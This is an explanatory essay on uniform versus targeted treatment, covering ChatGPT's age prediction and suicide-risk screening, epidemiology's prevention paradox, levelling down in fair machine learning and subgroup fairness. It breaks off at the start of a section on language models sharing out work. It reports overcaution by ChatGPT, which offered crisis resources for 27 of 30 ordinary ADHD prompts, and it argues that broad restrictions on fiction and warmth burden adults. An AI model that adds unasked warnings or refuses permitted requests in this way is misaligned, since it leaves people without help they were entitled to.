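On October 14, 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* quotes him as saying that ChatGPT had become "less useful/enjoyable" for many people without mental health problems. He did not list the restrictions, but some users were already complaining about related changes. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, describes a petition with almost 6,000 signatures to keep GPT-4o, an older model that some people had become attached to, and complaints that OpenAI was moving users to a newer model without asking.

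Even then, OpenAI did not treat all users alike. In September it had begun sending conversations showing acute distress to slower models that follow safety guidelines more consistently, as Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported. Altman now said that new tools would let OpenAI relax the restrictions in most cases, and he promised erotica for verified adults in December, which required the company to tell adults from minors.

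### Estimating a user's age

OpenAI announced its plan to predict users' ages in September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025), the company puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when these principles conflict. When it is unsure of someone's age, it gives them the under-18 version of ChatGPT.

Age prediction reached most countries in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from the age they gave, how long the account has existed, when they are usually active and how they use ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics they talk about. If the model estimates that a user is under 18, ChatGPT limits content such as graphic violence, sexual, romantic or violent role play, and material that promotes unhealthy dieting.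 Adults can remove the limits by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company. Since August 2026, accounts estimated to belong to under-18s have gone into ChatGPT for Teens, which adds study tools and more alerts for parents, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

The age-prediction system misclassifies both adults and minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teenage version. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the system at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, it would misclassify about 12 million of the roughly 100 million minors who use ChatGPT each week. The Next Web reports an error rate of about 10% in internal tests but does not say how many of the errors involved adults.

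In August and September 2026, testers for Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media for families, posed as young teenagers on accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, on subjects such as puberty and middle-school homework, and eventually wrote that they were 13. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports that ChatGPT's replies acknowledged the stated age, but the accounts stayed in the adult version. A handful of accounts can't establish an error rate, and a week may be too short for a system that relies on patterns over time. But there was no visible change even after users said they were 13, which is much better evidence of age than the times of day when they use ChatGPT.

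OpenAI has delivered only part of the freedom it promised adults. In March 2026, it put the erotic mode on hold indefinitely and told the Financial Times that it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). The mode still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

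Age prediction sorts people into only two groups, so it replaces one uniform rule with two. Common Sense Media compared accounts registered to 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds and detected no meaningful difference in how ChatGPT treated them.

Age is also a poor proxy for suicide risk. If 100 million of 900 million users are under 18, they make up 11% of users and, if their risk is the same as adults', 11% of those at risk. Even if they were three times as likely as adults to be at risk, 73% of the people at risk would be adults, and a perfect age check would not protect them. OpenAI has other reasons to treat teenagers differently, including their weaker impulse control and greater sensitivity to their peers.

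### Restricting everyone or screening for risk

Suppose that OpenAI instead screened directly for suicide risk. Of a million users, 1,500 are at risk. Suppose the detector has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the people at risk, and a specificity of 95%, meaning it wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
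| Not at risk | 49,925 | 948,575 | 998,500 |

Only 2.6% of the people flagged are at risk, because 5% of the very large group who aren't at risk is far more people than 90% of the very small group who are. OpenAI acknowledges this and compares it to testing for a rare disease. The company has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of unsafe conversations.

These error rates are invented. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of users could not by itself have produced an estimate as low as 0.15%, so OpenAI must have used a more specific detector or corrected for false alarms. A detector with a specificity of 99.9% would raise only about 1,000 false alarms, and 57% of the people it flagged would be at risk.

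Whether 2.6% is too low depends on what happens to the people flagged. Let the cost of restricting one person who doesn't need it be 1, and let the cost of leaving one person at risk unprotected be *R*. Assume for now that the restriction fully protects people at risk and costs them nothing. For a million users, the total costs are:

- restrict nobody: 1,500*R*
- restrict those flagged: 150*R* + 49,925
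- restrict everyone: 998,500

| Cost of a missed case (*R*) | Restrict nobody | Restrict those flagged | Restrict everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | **15,000** | 51,425 | 998,500 |
| 100 | 150,000 | **64,925** | 998,500 |
| 1,000 | 1,500,000 | **199,925** | 998,500 |
| 10,000 | 15,000,000 | 1,549,925 | **998,500** |

Screening is the best choice when *R* is between about 37 and 6,324. These limits are the number of people not at risk for each person at risk in the two groups. Among the people flagged, there are 37 false alarms for each person at risk, so restricting them is worthwhile if protecting one person justifies restricting 37 others. Among the people not flagged, the ratio is 6,324 to one.

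Without a detector, a company can only restrict everyone or nobody, and restricting everyone is better once *R* exceeds 666. A company that considered a missed case 2,000 times as bad as a needless restriction would therefore restrict everyone until it had a good enough detector, then switch to screening. Altman described the same order of events, although he gave no such figures.

The calculation is sensitive to how well the restriction works. If it protects only one in ten of the people at risk who receive it, *R* has to be ten times as high to justify either policy, so screening is best when *R* is between about 370 and 63,240. OpenAI's published results don't show how well the restriction works, because they measure ChatGPT's answers and not what happened to users. The company estimates that its October 2025 update reduced undesired responses about suicide and self-harm by 65%. When clinicians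 judged whether responses were desirable, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

The assumed sensitivity may also be too high. Common Sense Media's testers opened more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to parents' accounts and explicitly disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an eating disorder on every one. They continued for up to an hour, but no parent account received an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, but some of the test accounts had been linked for longer.

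A detector doesn't have to trigger the same restriction for everyone it flags. Showing someone a helpline number takes only a few seconds of their time, so it can be worthwhile even when the chance that they need it is far below 2.6%. Contacting their family or the police may harm them seriously if the alarm is false, so it requires much stronger evidence.

A second check can provide some of that evidence. Since May 2026, adults have been able to choose someone for ChatGPT to alert if they seem at serious risk of self-harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表* (2026) explains that trained reviewers as well as automated systems assess the danger. If the reviewers had the same error rates as the detector in the example, and their errors were unrelated to the detector's, they would confirm 1,215 of the 1,350 people at risk and 2,496 of the 49,925 false alarms. About a third of the alerts would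 then concern someone at risk, but the two stages together would miss 285 people instead of 150. The feature helps only those who turn it on, and NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) warns that someone in crisis may find it hard to set up.

Teenagers may stop reading crisis resources if ChatGPT offers them too often. In Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT for Teens offered them in response to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, although clinicians thought that none of the 30 called for them. When clinicians did think a crisis resource was warranted, the share of responses that named a hotline fell from 33% before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens to 23% afterwards. Updates to the underlying model between the two rounds of tests may explain part of that drop.

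### The privacy cost of screening

Screening requires information about every user, including the 998,500 in a million who are not at risk, while a restriction on everyone requires none. To detect suicidal intent, OpenAI has to analyze what people write in some of their most private conversations, and its reviewers also have to assess the danger for some alerts. People who know this may confide less, which would cause the detector to miss more cases and deprive them of a place to talk.

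Age prediction uses less intimate information than a selfie or identity document, but people who want to correct or avoid it have to provide one or both. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once the company Persona has verified it. Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government identity document or, in Italy, both. It deletes these within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. That limits the damage from a leak at OpenAI, but an adult mistaken for a teenager must still give this information to a company they didn't choose, or accept the restrictions.

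The earlier calculation can include the loss of privacy as a harm *s* for each person screened, or 1,000,000*s* in total. If *R* is 1,000, screening is still the best choice unless *s* is more than about 0.8, or 80% of the harm of being restricted. If *R* is 100, screening reduces total harm much less, and an *s* of only 0.09 is enough to make doing nothing better. Screening remains the best choice at the largest privacy loss, about 0.85 per person, when *R* is near 666, the point at which restricting everyone does as much harm as restricting nobody. As *R* moves away from 666 in either direction, one of those two policies improves relative to screening, so a smaller loss of privacy is enough to make that policy better.

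### Many people at small risk

In *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985), the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued for treating everyone, because a large number of people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. His example was Down's syndrome, which becomes much more likely as mothers get older. Mothers aged 40 or over had the highest individual risk but only 13% of the babies with the condition. Mothers under 30 had about half of the affected babies, because they had so many more babies overall.

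A programme aimed at the high-risk group would miss most cases in such a population, even if it identified the group perfectly. Rose therefore favoured measures that reduce everyone's risk a little, such as changing a whole country's diet. The drawback, which he called the prevention paradox, is that a measure that greatly benefits a population offers little to each person who takes part.

Trials of the polypill, a tablet that combines several heart drugs in fixed doses, provide some of the best evidence that one treatment can work for many different people. In 2003, Nicholas Wald and Malcolm Law proposed giving such a pill to everyone aged 55 or over, without first measuring their blood pressure or cholesterol.

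The PolyIran trial, published by Roshandel and colleagues in 2019, randomly assigned whole villages in Iran to health advice alone or to advice plus a daily polypill. It included 6,838 people aged 50 or over, some of whom already had heart disease. Over five years, 8.8% of those who received only advice had a major cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack or stroke, compared with 5.9% of those offered the pill. Offering the pill for five years prevented one event for about every 34 people.

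TIPS-3, which Yusuf and colleagues published in 2021, tested a different polypill on 5,713 people who had no cardiovascular disease but were at intermediate or high risk of it. After an average of 4.6 years, 4.4% of those given the polypill had had a cardiovascular event, compared with 5.5% of those given a placebo, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The rate was 4.1% with both the polypill and aspirin, compared with 5.8% with two placebos, so about 58 people had to take the combination to prevent one event.

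These results support a fixed treatment, but they don't show that treating everyone is better than screening, because neither trial compared the polypill with drugs chosen for each patient. TIPS-3 also used a risk score to select its participants. Other arguments for skipping individual tests are that they cost money, that they poorly predict who will have a heart attack, and that many patients never get the right prescriptions.

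### When Rose's argument applies to a chatbot

Rose's argument applies most directly if the people flagged account for only a small share of the harm. In the example above, the 5% who are flagged include 90% of the people at risk. But many people hide suicidal thoughts. If the detector found only 40% of those at risk, it would miss 900 people in every million users, and restricting everyone would become the best choice once *R* exceeded about 1,054 instead of 6,324.

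The measure must also place very little burden on ordinary users. Rose warned that a measure that exposes many people to even a small danger can easily do more harm than good. He gave the example of clofibrate, a cholesterol drug that seemed to kill more people than it saved in a large trial, although its fatal complications affected only about one person in 1,000 each year. Rose was more willing to recommend mass measures that removed an unnatural cause of disease, such as smoking, than measures that added something new, such as a drug.

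By that standard, OpenAI had good reason to train the default model to stop affirming delusions and to notice indirect signs of distress. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet loses almost nothing from this change, and it can protect people whom no detector has flagged. Reminders to take a break in long sessions also inconvenience users very little. Everyone gets the same model, but its behaviour depends on what they write, much as a single pollution tax leads different factories to cut their emissions by different amounts.

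Restrictions on fiction, sexual content or a chatbot's warmth are harder to defend in this way. They take something from adults who value it and, like a uniform limit on garden watering, burden some people far more than others. Nobody has tested their benefits in trials like those of the polypill. They may also harm some of the people they are meant to protect. When a chatbot turns lonely people away, some may call a friend instead, but others may have nobody to talk to.

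### One response for everyone who might send a message

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that describes how it wants its Claude models to behave and gives them advice on a similar problem. Claude usually can't verify who is writing to it, so Anthropic suggests that it imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send a message in a given context and ask which way of responding would be best overall. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, could use its help to harm others. It can grant other requests even if most senders have bad intentions, because little harm could result or the benefits are large.

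This is the screening calculation applied to a message. If two people send exactly the same words in the same context, the model has no information to distinguish them, so it has to choose one response for both. The best response is the one with the highest total net benefit across everyone who might be writing.

Choosing at random among several responses can't improve on this, because the expected benefit of a mixture is an average of the benefits of the responses in it. A good answer about medicine does not get worse when a thousand other people receive it, unlike a road or a car charger, which serves each person less well when many others use it.

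Suppose 10,000 people ask for the maximum dose of a common painkiller. A plain answer is worth 1 unit to each ordinary sender but does 1,000 units of harm to each person at risk of suicide. Adding a warning and a helpline number lowers the value to 0.9 and the harm to 200. Withholding the dose and offering support has a value of 0 for everyone. The table shows the total benefit in three contexts with different numbers of people at risk.

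| Response | No other context (15 at risk) | After talk of hopelessness (500 at risk) | In an app for hospital staff (1 at risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | −5,015 | −490,500 | **8,999** |
| Answer with warning and helpline | **5,987** | −91,450 | 8,799 |
| Support without the dose | 0 | **0** | 0 |

Each context has its own best response. Without other information, the best response differs from both the one ordinary senders would prefer and the one safest for people at risk. Similarly, the constitution says that Claude might give more latitude on maximum doses to someone who is probably a doctor, while remembering that people can pretend to be doctors.

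The method requires a good guess about who is writing, and a model that overestimates the number of dangerous or vulnerable senders will be too restrictive with everyone. The method also uses only information from the conversation and its setting. OpenAI's age prediction adds information from the whole account, which can distinguish between people who send identical messages, but OpenAI has to collect and analyze that information.

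Systems can also lose information they already have. In one Common Sense Media test, a tester on a 13-year-old's account described going three days without sleep, hearing voices and receiving secret messages, then claimed to have been joking and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT recommended talking to an adult but also removed the disclosures from its memory. If the user returned the next day with an ordinary question, a system that relied on that memory would have no reason to treat them differently from any other 13-year-old.

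## Classifiers made fair by serving everyone worse

Researchers who study fairness in machine learning usually worry that a system treats groups differently when it shouldn't. They work on classifiers, models that sort people into categories such as "high risk" and "low risk", and they often require some rate to be equal in every group. An equal rate is a goal for the whole population, and an optimizer can meet it by serving everyone equally badly.

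### Three definitions of fairness

Let A be a person's group, Y whether they have a disease (1 if they do, 0 if not) and Ŷ the classifier's prediction (1 if it flags them as sick, 0 if not). P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the share of group a that the classifier flags.

Demographic parity requires the classifier to flag the same share of any two groups, a and b:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

This takes no account of who is actually sick. If a disease affects 20% of old people and 5% of young people, a perfect classifier violates demographic parity. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds, which compares sick people with sick people and healthy people with healthy people:

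P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

A perfect classifier always meets this condition. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires it only for y = 1, so the classifier must find the same share of sick people in each group, but its false alarm rate may differ between groups.

Individual fairness compares people instead of groups. According to *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), a classifier should treat two people similarly if they are similar in the ways that matter for the task. The survey *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* (2021) gives the formula for two people, i and j:

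D(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ≤ d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here d measures how much the two people differ and D how much their results differ.

A classifier can satisfy demographic parity and equalized odds, which compare groups, and still make an arbitrary decision about a particular person. Individual fairness requires that any two similar people be treated similarly, but somebody has to define how similar they are. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) leaves individual fairness out of a large comparison of methods, partly because similarity is hard to define for photographs. Individual fairness can also conflict with demographic parity. *Fairness Through Awareness* shows that the first guarantees the second only if the groups themselves are similar in the relevant ways.

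### The same answer for everyone

A classifier satisfies both group definitions if it flags everybody, because every probability in the equations is then 1. It also satisfies them if it flags nobody, which makes every probability 0, or if it flags 30% of people at random, which makes every probability 0.3. A classifier that gives everyone the same answer even satisfies individual fairness, because its results for any two people differ by 0.

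Designers don't want such a classifier, so they ask the optimizer for accuracy as well. A common method is to minimize

error + λ × gap

where the gap measures how far the classifier is from equal rates, and λ is the weight on fairness. A larger λ makes the optimizer give up more accuracy to narrow the gap. Whether it ends up treating everyone alike depends on which rules it can choose from.

Suppose an employer interviews everyone who reaches a cutoff score on a test. Scores are spread evenly from 20 to 100 in group A and from 0 to 80 in group B.

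| Cutoff for everyone | Share of A interviewed | Share of B interviewed | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 95% | 5 |
| 20 | 100% | 75% | 25 |
| 50 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 25 |
| 80 | 25% | 0% | 25 |
| 96 | 5% | 0% | 5 |

The gap is 25 points at every cutoff from 20 to 80. To get it down to 5 points with a single cutoff, the employer has to interview almost everyone or almost no one. With separate cutoffs of 60 for A and 40 for B, it could interview half of each group. A strong fairness penalty therefore pushes this optimizer towards treating almost everyone the same if it can adjust only one cutoff, and towards a different cutoff for each group if it can adjust two.

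### Twenty more missed cases

Suppose two groups, A and B, each have 100 sick people. A test finds 90 of them in A and 70 in B, and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy people in each group. Equalized odds requires the detection rate and the false alarm rate to be the same in both groups. If the test can't find more sick people in B without raising more false alarms, and the designer won't accept more, the only way to meet the requirement is to reduce the number found in A to 70.

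A programmer could do this by using the test on three quarters of the people in A and flagging one in ten of the rest at random. This would find 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 10 = 70 of A's sick people and still wrongly flag 10% of its healthy ones. The classifier would satisfy equalized odds exactly, but it would miss 20 more sick people than before. This is levelling down, which means reaching equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone.

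| Outcome | Found in A | Found in B | Missed in total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 90 | 70 | 40 | 20 |
| A lowered to B's rate | 70 | 70 | 60 | 0 |
| Both moved to the middle | 80 | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| B raised part of the way | 90 | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| B raised to A's rate | 90 | 90 | 20 | 0 |
| Nobody flagged | 0 | 0 | 200 | 0 |

Four of the outcomes have no gap, but the number of missed cases ranges from 20 to 200. A designer who looks only at the gap can't tell these four apart and would rate them all above raising B part of the way, even though that finds more sick people than three of them.

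If only the detection rates have to match, an optimizer that maximizes accuracy tends to settle on a rate between the groups' original ones. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) explain why in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. The optimizer changes the least certain answers first, because changing them reduces accuracy the least. If a person has a 50% chance of being sick, either answer is equally likely to be wrong. Further changes affect more certain answers, so each one reduces accuracy more.

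The optimizer can close the 20-point gap by raising B's detection rate, lowering A's, or both, and each further point of change in a group adds more to the loss than the last. If a change of x points in either group adds x² to the loss, moving each group by 10 points adds 200, while raising B by 20 adds 400. The optimizer therefore finds ten more sick people in B and ten fewer in A, although missing people in A doesn't help anyone in B. Mittelstadt and colleagues call this levelling down too. Ordinary accuracy counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary scan as equally bad, so it understates the harm of missing more sick people in A.

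### Experiments on photographs and patients

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, tested fairness methods on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. The models had to recognize features such as glasses, and the researchers compared average accuracy across 13 features for people labelled male and for everyone else. The methods included training on more examples from some groups, penalizing differences in error rates between groups, and training models to ignore gender. Every existing method they tested lowered accuracy for both groups, and the gap narrowed because the group with higher initial accuracy lost more.

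Zietlow and colleagues attribute this to the capacity of neural networks, which can fit their training photographs almost perfectly. A model that makes no errors in training has no gap in error rates between groups, so a penalty on that gap has nothing to correct. The gap appears on new photographs, where it depends on how well the model generalizes. A method can still narrow it by making the model worse, for instance by adding noise to its training.

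A model can also become more accurate, both overall and for the worse-off group, but score as less fair. With 10,000 training photographs, the researchers' own method, which generates extra synthetic ones, raised the worse-off group's accuracy from 85.68% to 85.93% and overall accuracy from 89.41% to 89.57%. But the gap between groups in how often the model correctly recognized a feature, which is used to test for equal opportunity, grew from 23.2 to 25.0 points.

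Medical data show a similar pattern. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) used records of 198,644 hospital patients at Stanford, 8.1 million patients in an insurance database and 26,170 patients in intensive care. They trained neural networks to predict outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay or readmission within 30 days. For 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute (race and ethnicity, sex or age), they tried six fairness penalties with ten values of λ from 0.001 to 10.

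With few exceptions, penalties for violating equalized odds or equal opportunity made predictions steadily worse for every group as the penalty's weight, λ, rose. Penalties for violating demographic parity had more mixed effects, and one improved readmission predictions for Black patients at Stanford. When λ was 3.6, the probability that the model ranked a patient who was later readmitted above one who wasn't rose from 0.66 to 0.69, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In another case, a penalty meant to equalize results for men and women slightly widened the gap it targeted. Pfohl and colleagues caution that using a penalty may exaggerate the losses, and that setting a firm limit on the gap might reduce accuracy less.

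### Newer tests

Tan and colleagues tested 13 methods on seven sets of images, including two of skin lesions. They carefully tuned an ordinary model for each data set, since a poorly tuned one would be easy to beat. They compared each method's effect on the better-off and worse-off groups. If any of a method's models improved results for both groups on validation data, they picked one of those, so the losses on the test data are not due to choosing models only for equality.

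| Method | Both groups better | Only the worse-off group better | Both groups worse | Only the better-off group better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment (randomly alters training images) | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FSCL (learns features shared across groups) | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| GapReg (penalizes the gap) | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| GroupDRO (focuses on the group with the largest error) | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| All 13 methods | 29 | 9 | 39 | 13 |

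Both groups did worse in 39 of the 90 comparisons. RandAugment, which was not designed for fairness, was the only method that helped both groups every time. Many of the differences were small. On CelebA, for instance, GapReg narrowed the accuracy gap from 6.8 to 5.9 points, while the worse-off group's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 83.2%.

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, found much larger losses on US survey data, in tasks such as predicting people's income and employment. One method set a separate cutoff for each group to satisfy equalized odds. It narrowed the gap between combinations of race and sex by 8.7 points but lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, both overall and for the worst-off combination.

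These figures overstate the harm, because the method aimed for balanced accuracy, which weights people with and without the outcome equally. By that measure, the loss was 5.7 points overall and 3.2 for the worst-off combination. When the method narrowed a race or sex gap, it came within one point of the ordinary model's accuracy in only 1.7% of cases, so few careful developers would use the resulting models. But the result shows how equalized odds can force levelling down because, as Tomar explains, it allows no group a better combination of detections and false alarms than the test can achieve for the group it serves worst.

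Levelling down has also affected a product in use. Under a legal settlement over discrimination, Meta changed how it delivers adverts for opportunities such as housing, to reduce differences between the people who were eligible to see an advert and those who saw it. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the system reduced these differences but also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the adverts. The settlement's measures did not require the total number of views to stay the same.

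### Raising the lower rate

One remedy is to judge a classifier by its results for the worst-off group instead of by the gap between groups. In the two-group example, lowering A's detection rate to 70% doesn't improve the classifier by this measure, because the lowest rate is still 70%. A developer can train a model, measure each group's error on data the model has not seen, collect or generate more examples for the group with the highest error, and repeat. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) proves in a model of yes-or-no decisions that putting more weight on the worst-off group never lowers any group's acceptance rate. Putting more weight on equality can lower the better-off group's rate.

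The choice of data matters as much as the choice of goal. GroupDRO focuses on the group with the largest error, yet it made both groups worse on five of the seven image data sets. This fits Zietlow and colleagues' explanation, because a network's errors on its training data do little to predict which group it will later classify badly. When they used separate data to find the worst-off group and made synthetic photographs for it, accuracy for the worst-off of four groups rose from 61.7% to 68.1%. Overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%, so results got worse for some other people.

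Focusing on the worst-off group also doesn't protect the other groups. If A fell from 90 to 75 while B stayed at 70, the lowest rate would still be 70. Developers can require that no group do worse than under the ordinary model. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equality with a baseline for each group, and *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) gets the same protection by maximizing the smallest relative improvement of any group. Keeping the ordinary model would give every group an improvement of zero, so the best solution can't give any group less than that.

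Such protection can require a larger budget. In *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (2026), a study of pollution policy, the planner guaranteed low-poverty areas the benefit they would have got from the most efficient policy on a 20% budget. With this guarantee, a fair policy needed a budget of at least 30% and left a larger gap between areas than a fair policy without the guarantee.

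Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead of equal ones. A hospital would first decide which error does the most harm, here a missed cancer, and then set a minimum detection rate for every group, say 80%. It would lower the cutoff for group B until the test found 80 of its 100 sick people, and leave A at 90. Finally, it would count the extra false alarms in B and decide whether to raise the minimum.

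Mittelstadt and colleagues tried this on census data with a model that predicted high income far less often for women than for men. Enforcing demographic parity in the usual way raised the rate for women and lowered it for men. A minimum rate could bring women up to the men's original level without changing the men's results, but it reduced overall accuracy more than ordinary parity did. A lower minimum gave women the same rate as ordinary parity, with higher accuracy. These results come from the same data used to set the cutoffs, so they illustrate the method but don't show how well it works on new people.

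Better information can remove the conflict, which the other remedies can only manage. If the test misses more people in B because its developers had few examples from B, collecting more may raise B's detection rate without adding false alarms. RandAugment's results suggest that more varied training images can help everyone at once. But more data won't help if the measurements themselves are worse for some people. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of pulse oximeters, which delayed treatment for patients from ethnic minorities during the COVID-19 pandemic by overestimating their blood oxygen.

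### Separate cutoffs and the law

The minimum-rate method gives each group its own cutoff, so two people with the same score can get different decisions. If the score means the same thing for both, this violates individual fairness. It can also be illegal. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids American employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cutoffs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer in the earlier example could not set the cutoff at 60 for men and 40 for women. With one cutoff, it could equalize the interview rates only by interviewing nearly everyone or nearly no one, unless it found a different test.

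That law covers jobs, not cancer screening, but many countries have broader bans on treating people less favourably because of their sex or race. Removing group membership from the model's inputs doesn't necessarily prevent different treatment. Michael Lohaus and colleagues, cited by Mittelstadt and colleagues, found that several other ways to enforce demographic parity led to almost the same decisions about individuals as separate cutoffs.

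Developers can sometimes avoid using protected attributes. The method in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) forms its own groups from other data and trains a model for each. In its tests, every demographic group did at least as well as under an ordinary model, and none would have done better with another group's model. Developers still need demographic data to check how each group fares, but not to make decisions.

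### Is equality the wrong default?

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that the field has adopted strict equality by accident. Developers measure fairness as a gap because a gap is easy to calculate, and the software then narrows it in whatever way reduces accuracy least. Philosophers have long debated the levelling-down objection, which holds that equality is no improvement if it only makes some people worse off. If strict equality were all that mattered, a city could make public housing fair by abolishing it. Few egalitarians accept this conclusion, because most also care about how well people live.

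Levelling down can do more than material harm. After a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them. Black and white residents were then equally unable to use the pools, but the closure showed contempt for the people who had asked to be let in. The Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971, in one of several cases where American courts have accepted levelling down.

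Defenders of parity can reply that it gives decision-makers an incentive to fix disparities. Hardt and colleagues argue that their criterion shifts the burden of inaccurate predictions from disadvantaged groups to decision-makers, who can reduce it by predicting better. A bank that has to match its worst error rates will lose money on loans to everyone, so it has a reason to find better information about the group it judges badly. This argument is weaker for a hospital, because the patient suffers most of the harm from a missed cancer. At Meta, advertisers and the people who no longer saw their adverts bore part of the burden.

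A temporary loss for everyone can also force a change. When Benton County, Oregon faced a lawsuit to stop it from marrying same-sex couples, it suspended marriage licences for all couples until the courts settled the question. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that developers could similarly hold back or weaken a model that works badly for one group, to make a company improve it. The county announced what it was doing and why, but fairness software usually levels down unnoticed.

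They also accept levelling down when one group's advantage comes at another's expense. If a college can't afford to fund women's sports as generously as men's, it has to cut the men's budget to make them equal. If a clinic has only 100 scans, each one it gives to group B is one fewer for group A. The earlier example involves no such trade-off, since finding a cancer in A doesn't prevent the test from finding one in B.

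Both sides can agree to use measures of equality as a warning. A hospital that finds a gap of 20 points can tell that something is wrong with the test, its data or the patients' access to care. They disagree mainly about whether to make the same number an optimizer's target.

### When group averages hide a subgroup

Equal rates can also conceal large differences between people in the same group. Suppose that 100 people of each kind apply for a loan, and a bank approves these numbers:

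| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100 | 0 | 100 of 200 |
| Young | 0 | 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Total | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

The bank approves half of the men, half of the women, half of the old and half of the young. It satisfies demographic parity by sex and by age, but rejects every old woman and every young man. Michael Kearns and colleagues called this fairness gerrymandering in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. They proposed subgroup fairness, which limits the violation for every subgroup g in a large collection:

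P(g) × |P(Ŷ = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | g)| ≤ γ

P(g) is the subgroup's share of the population, and γ is the largest violation the designer will accept. For old women, the left side is 0.25 × |0.5 − 0| = 0.125, so the bank fails if γ is 0.05.

Without weighting by size, the condition could become absurd. If the collection included each person as a subgroup of one, a γ of 0 would require everyone to have the same chance of approval, so demanding parity between smaller and smaller groups eventually leads to a uniform rule.

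Checking every subgroup is difficult because ten yes-or-no characteristics define about 59,000 of them, including those based on only some of the characteristics. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding a violation is as hard as a learning problem with no known efficient solution in the worst case, though ordinary machine-learning methods can often do it in practice. Their algorithm is a game between two programs. A learner proposes a classifier, an auditor searches for the subgroup with the largest violation, and the learner adjusts to reduce it. After many rounds, this produces a random mixture of classifiers that is close to the most accurate mixture meeting the condition.

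*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that in later experiments, common fairness methods often equalized results for each attribute but left substantial gaps between combinations of attributes. Tomar's results suggest some caution about such findings. When a method narrowed the gap by race or by sex, results for combinations of the two got worse by at least one measure in 69.9% of cases. But this also happened in 55.0% of comparisons between two ordinary models that differed only in their random seed and the data sampled with it. When Tomar excluded the method that set separate cutoffs, the rate for the remaining fairness methods was 46.9%, so they worsened results for combinations no more often than chance did.

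New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools to report results for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity as well as for each separately, but auditors may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

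## Language models asked to share out work and goods

A classifier follows the measure of fairness its designer wrote into it. Someone who asks a language model to share out work, money or belongings may only tell it to be fair, which leaves the model to interpret the word. In most of the published tests, the models gave some recipients far more than others, whereas a model that tends to treat everyone alike should give them similar shares.

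### A mayor with 12 workers

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) made each of 20 language models the mayor of a small town with a long list of tasks. For each task, the mayor picks one of 12 workers. The worker earns a commission whether or not they succeed, so every task counts as a benefit to whoever gets it. If the worker fails, the mayor can give the task to someone else. The mayor has instructions to allocate work "fairly and efficiently", but none on how to weigh fairness against efficiency.

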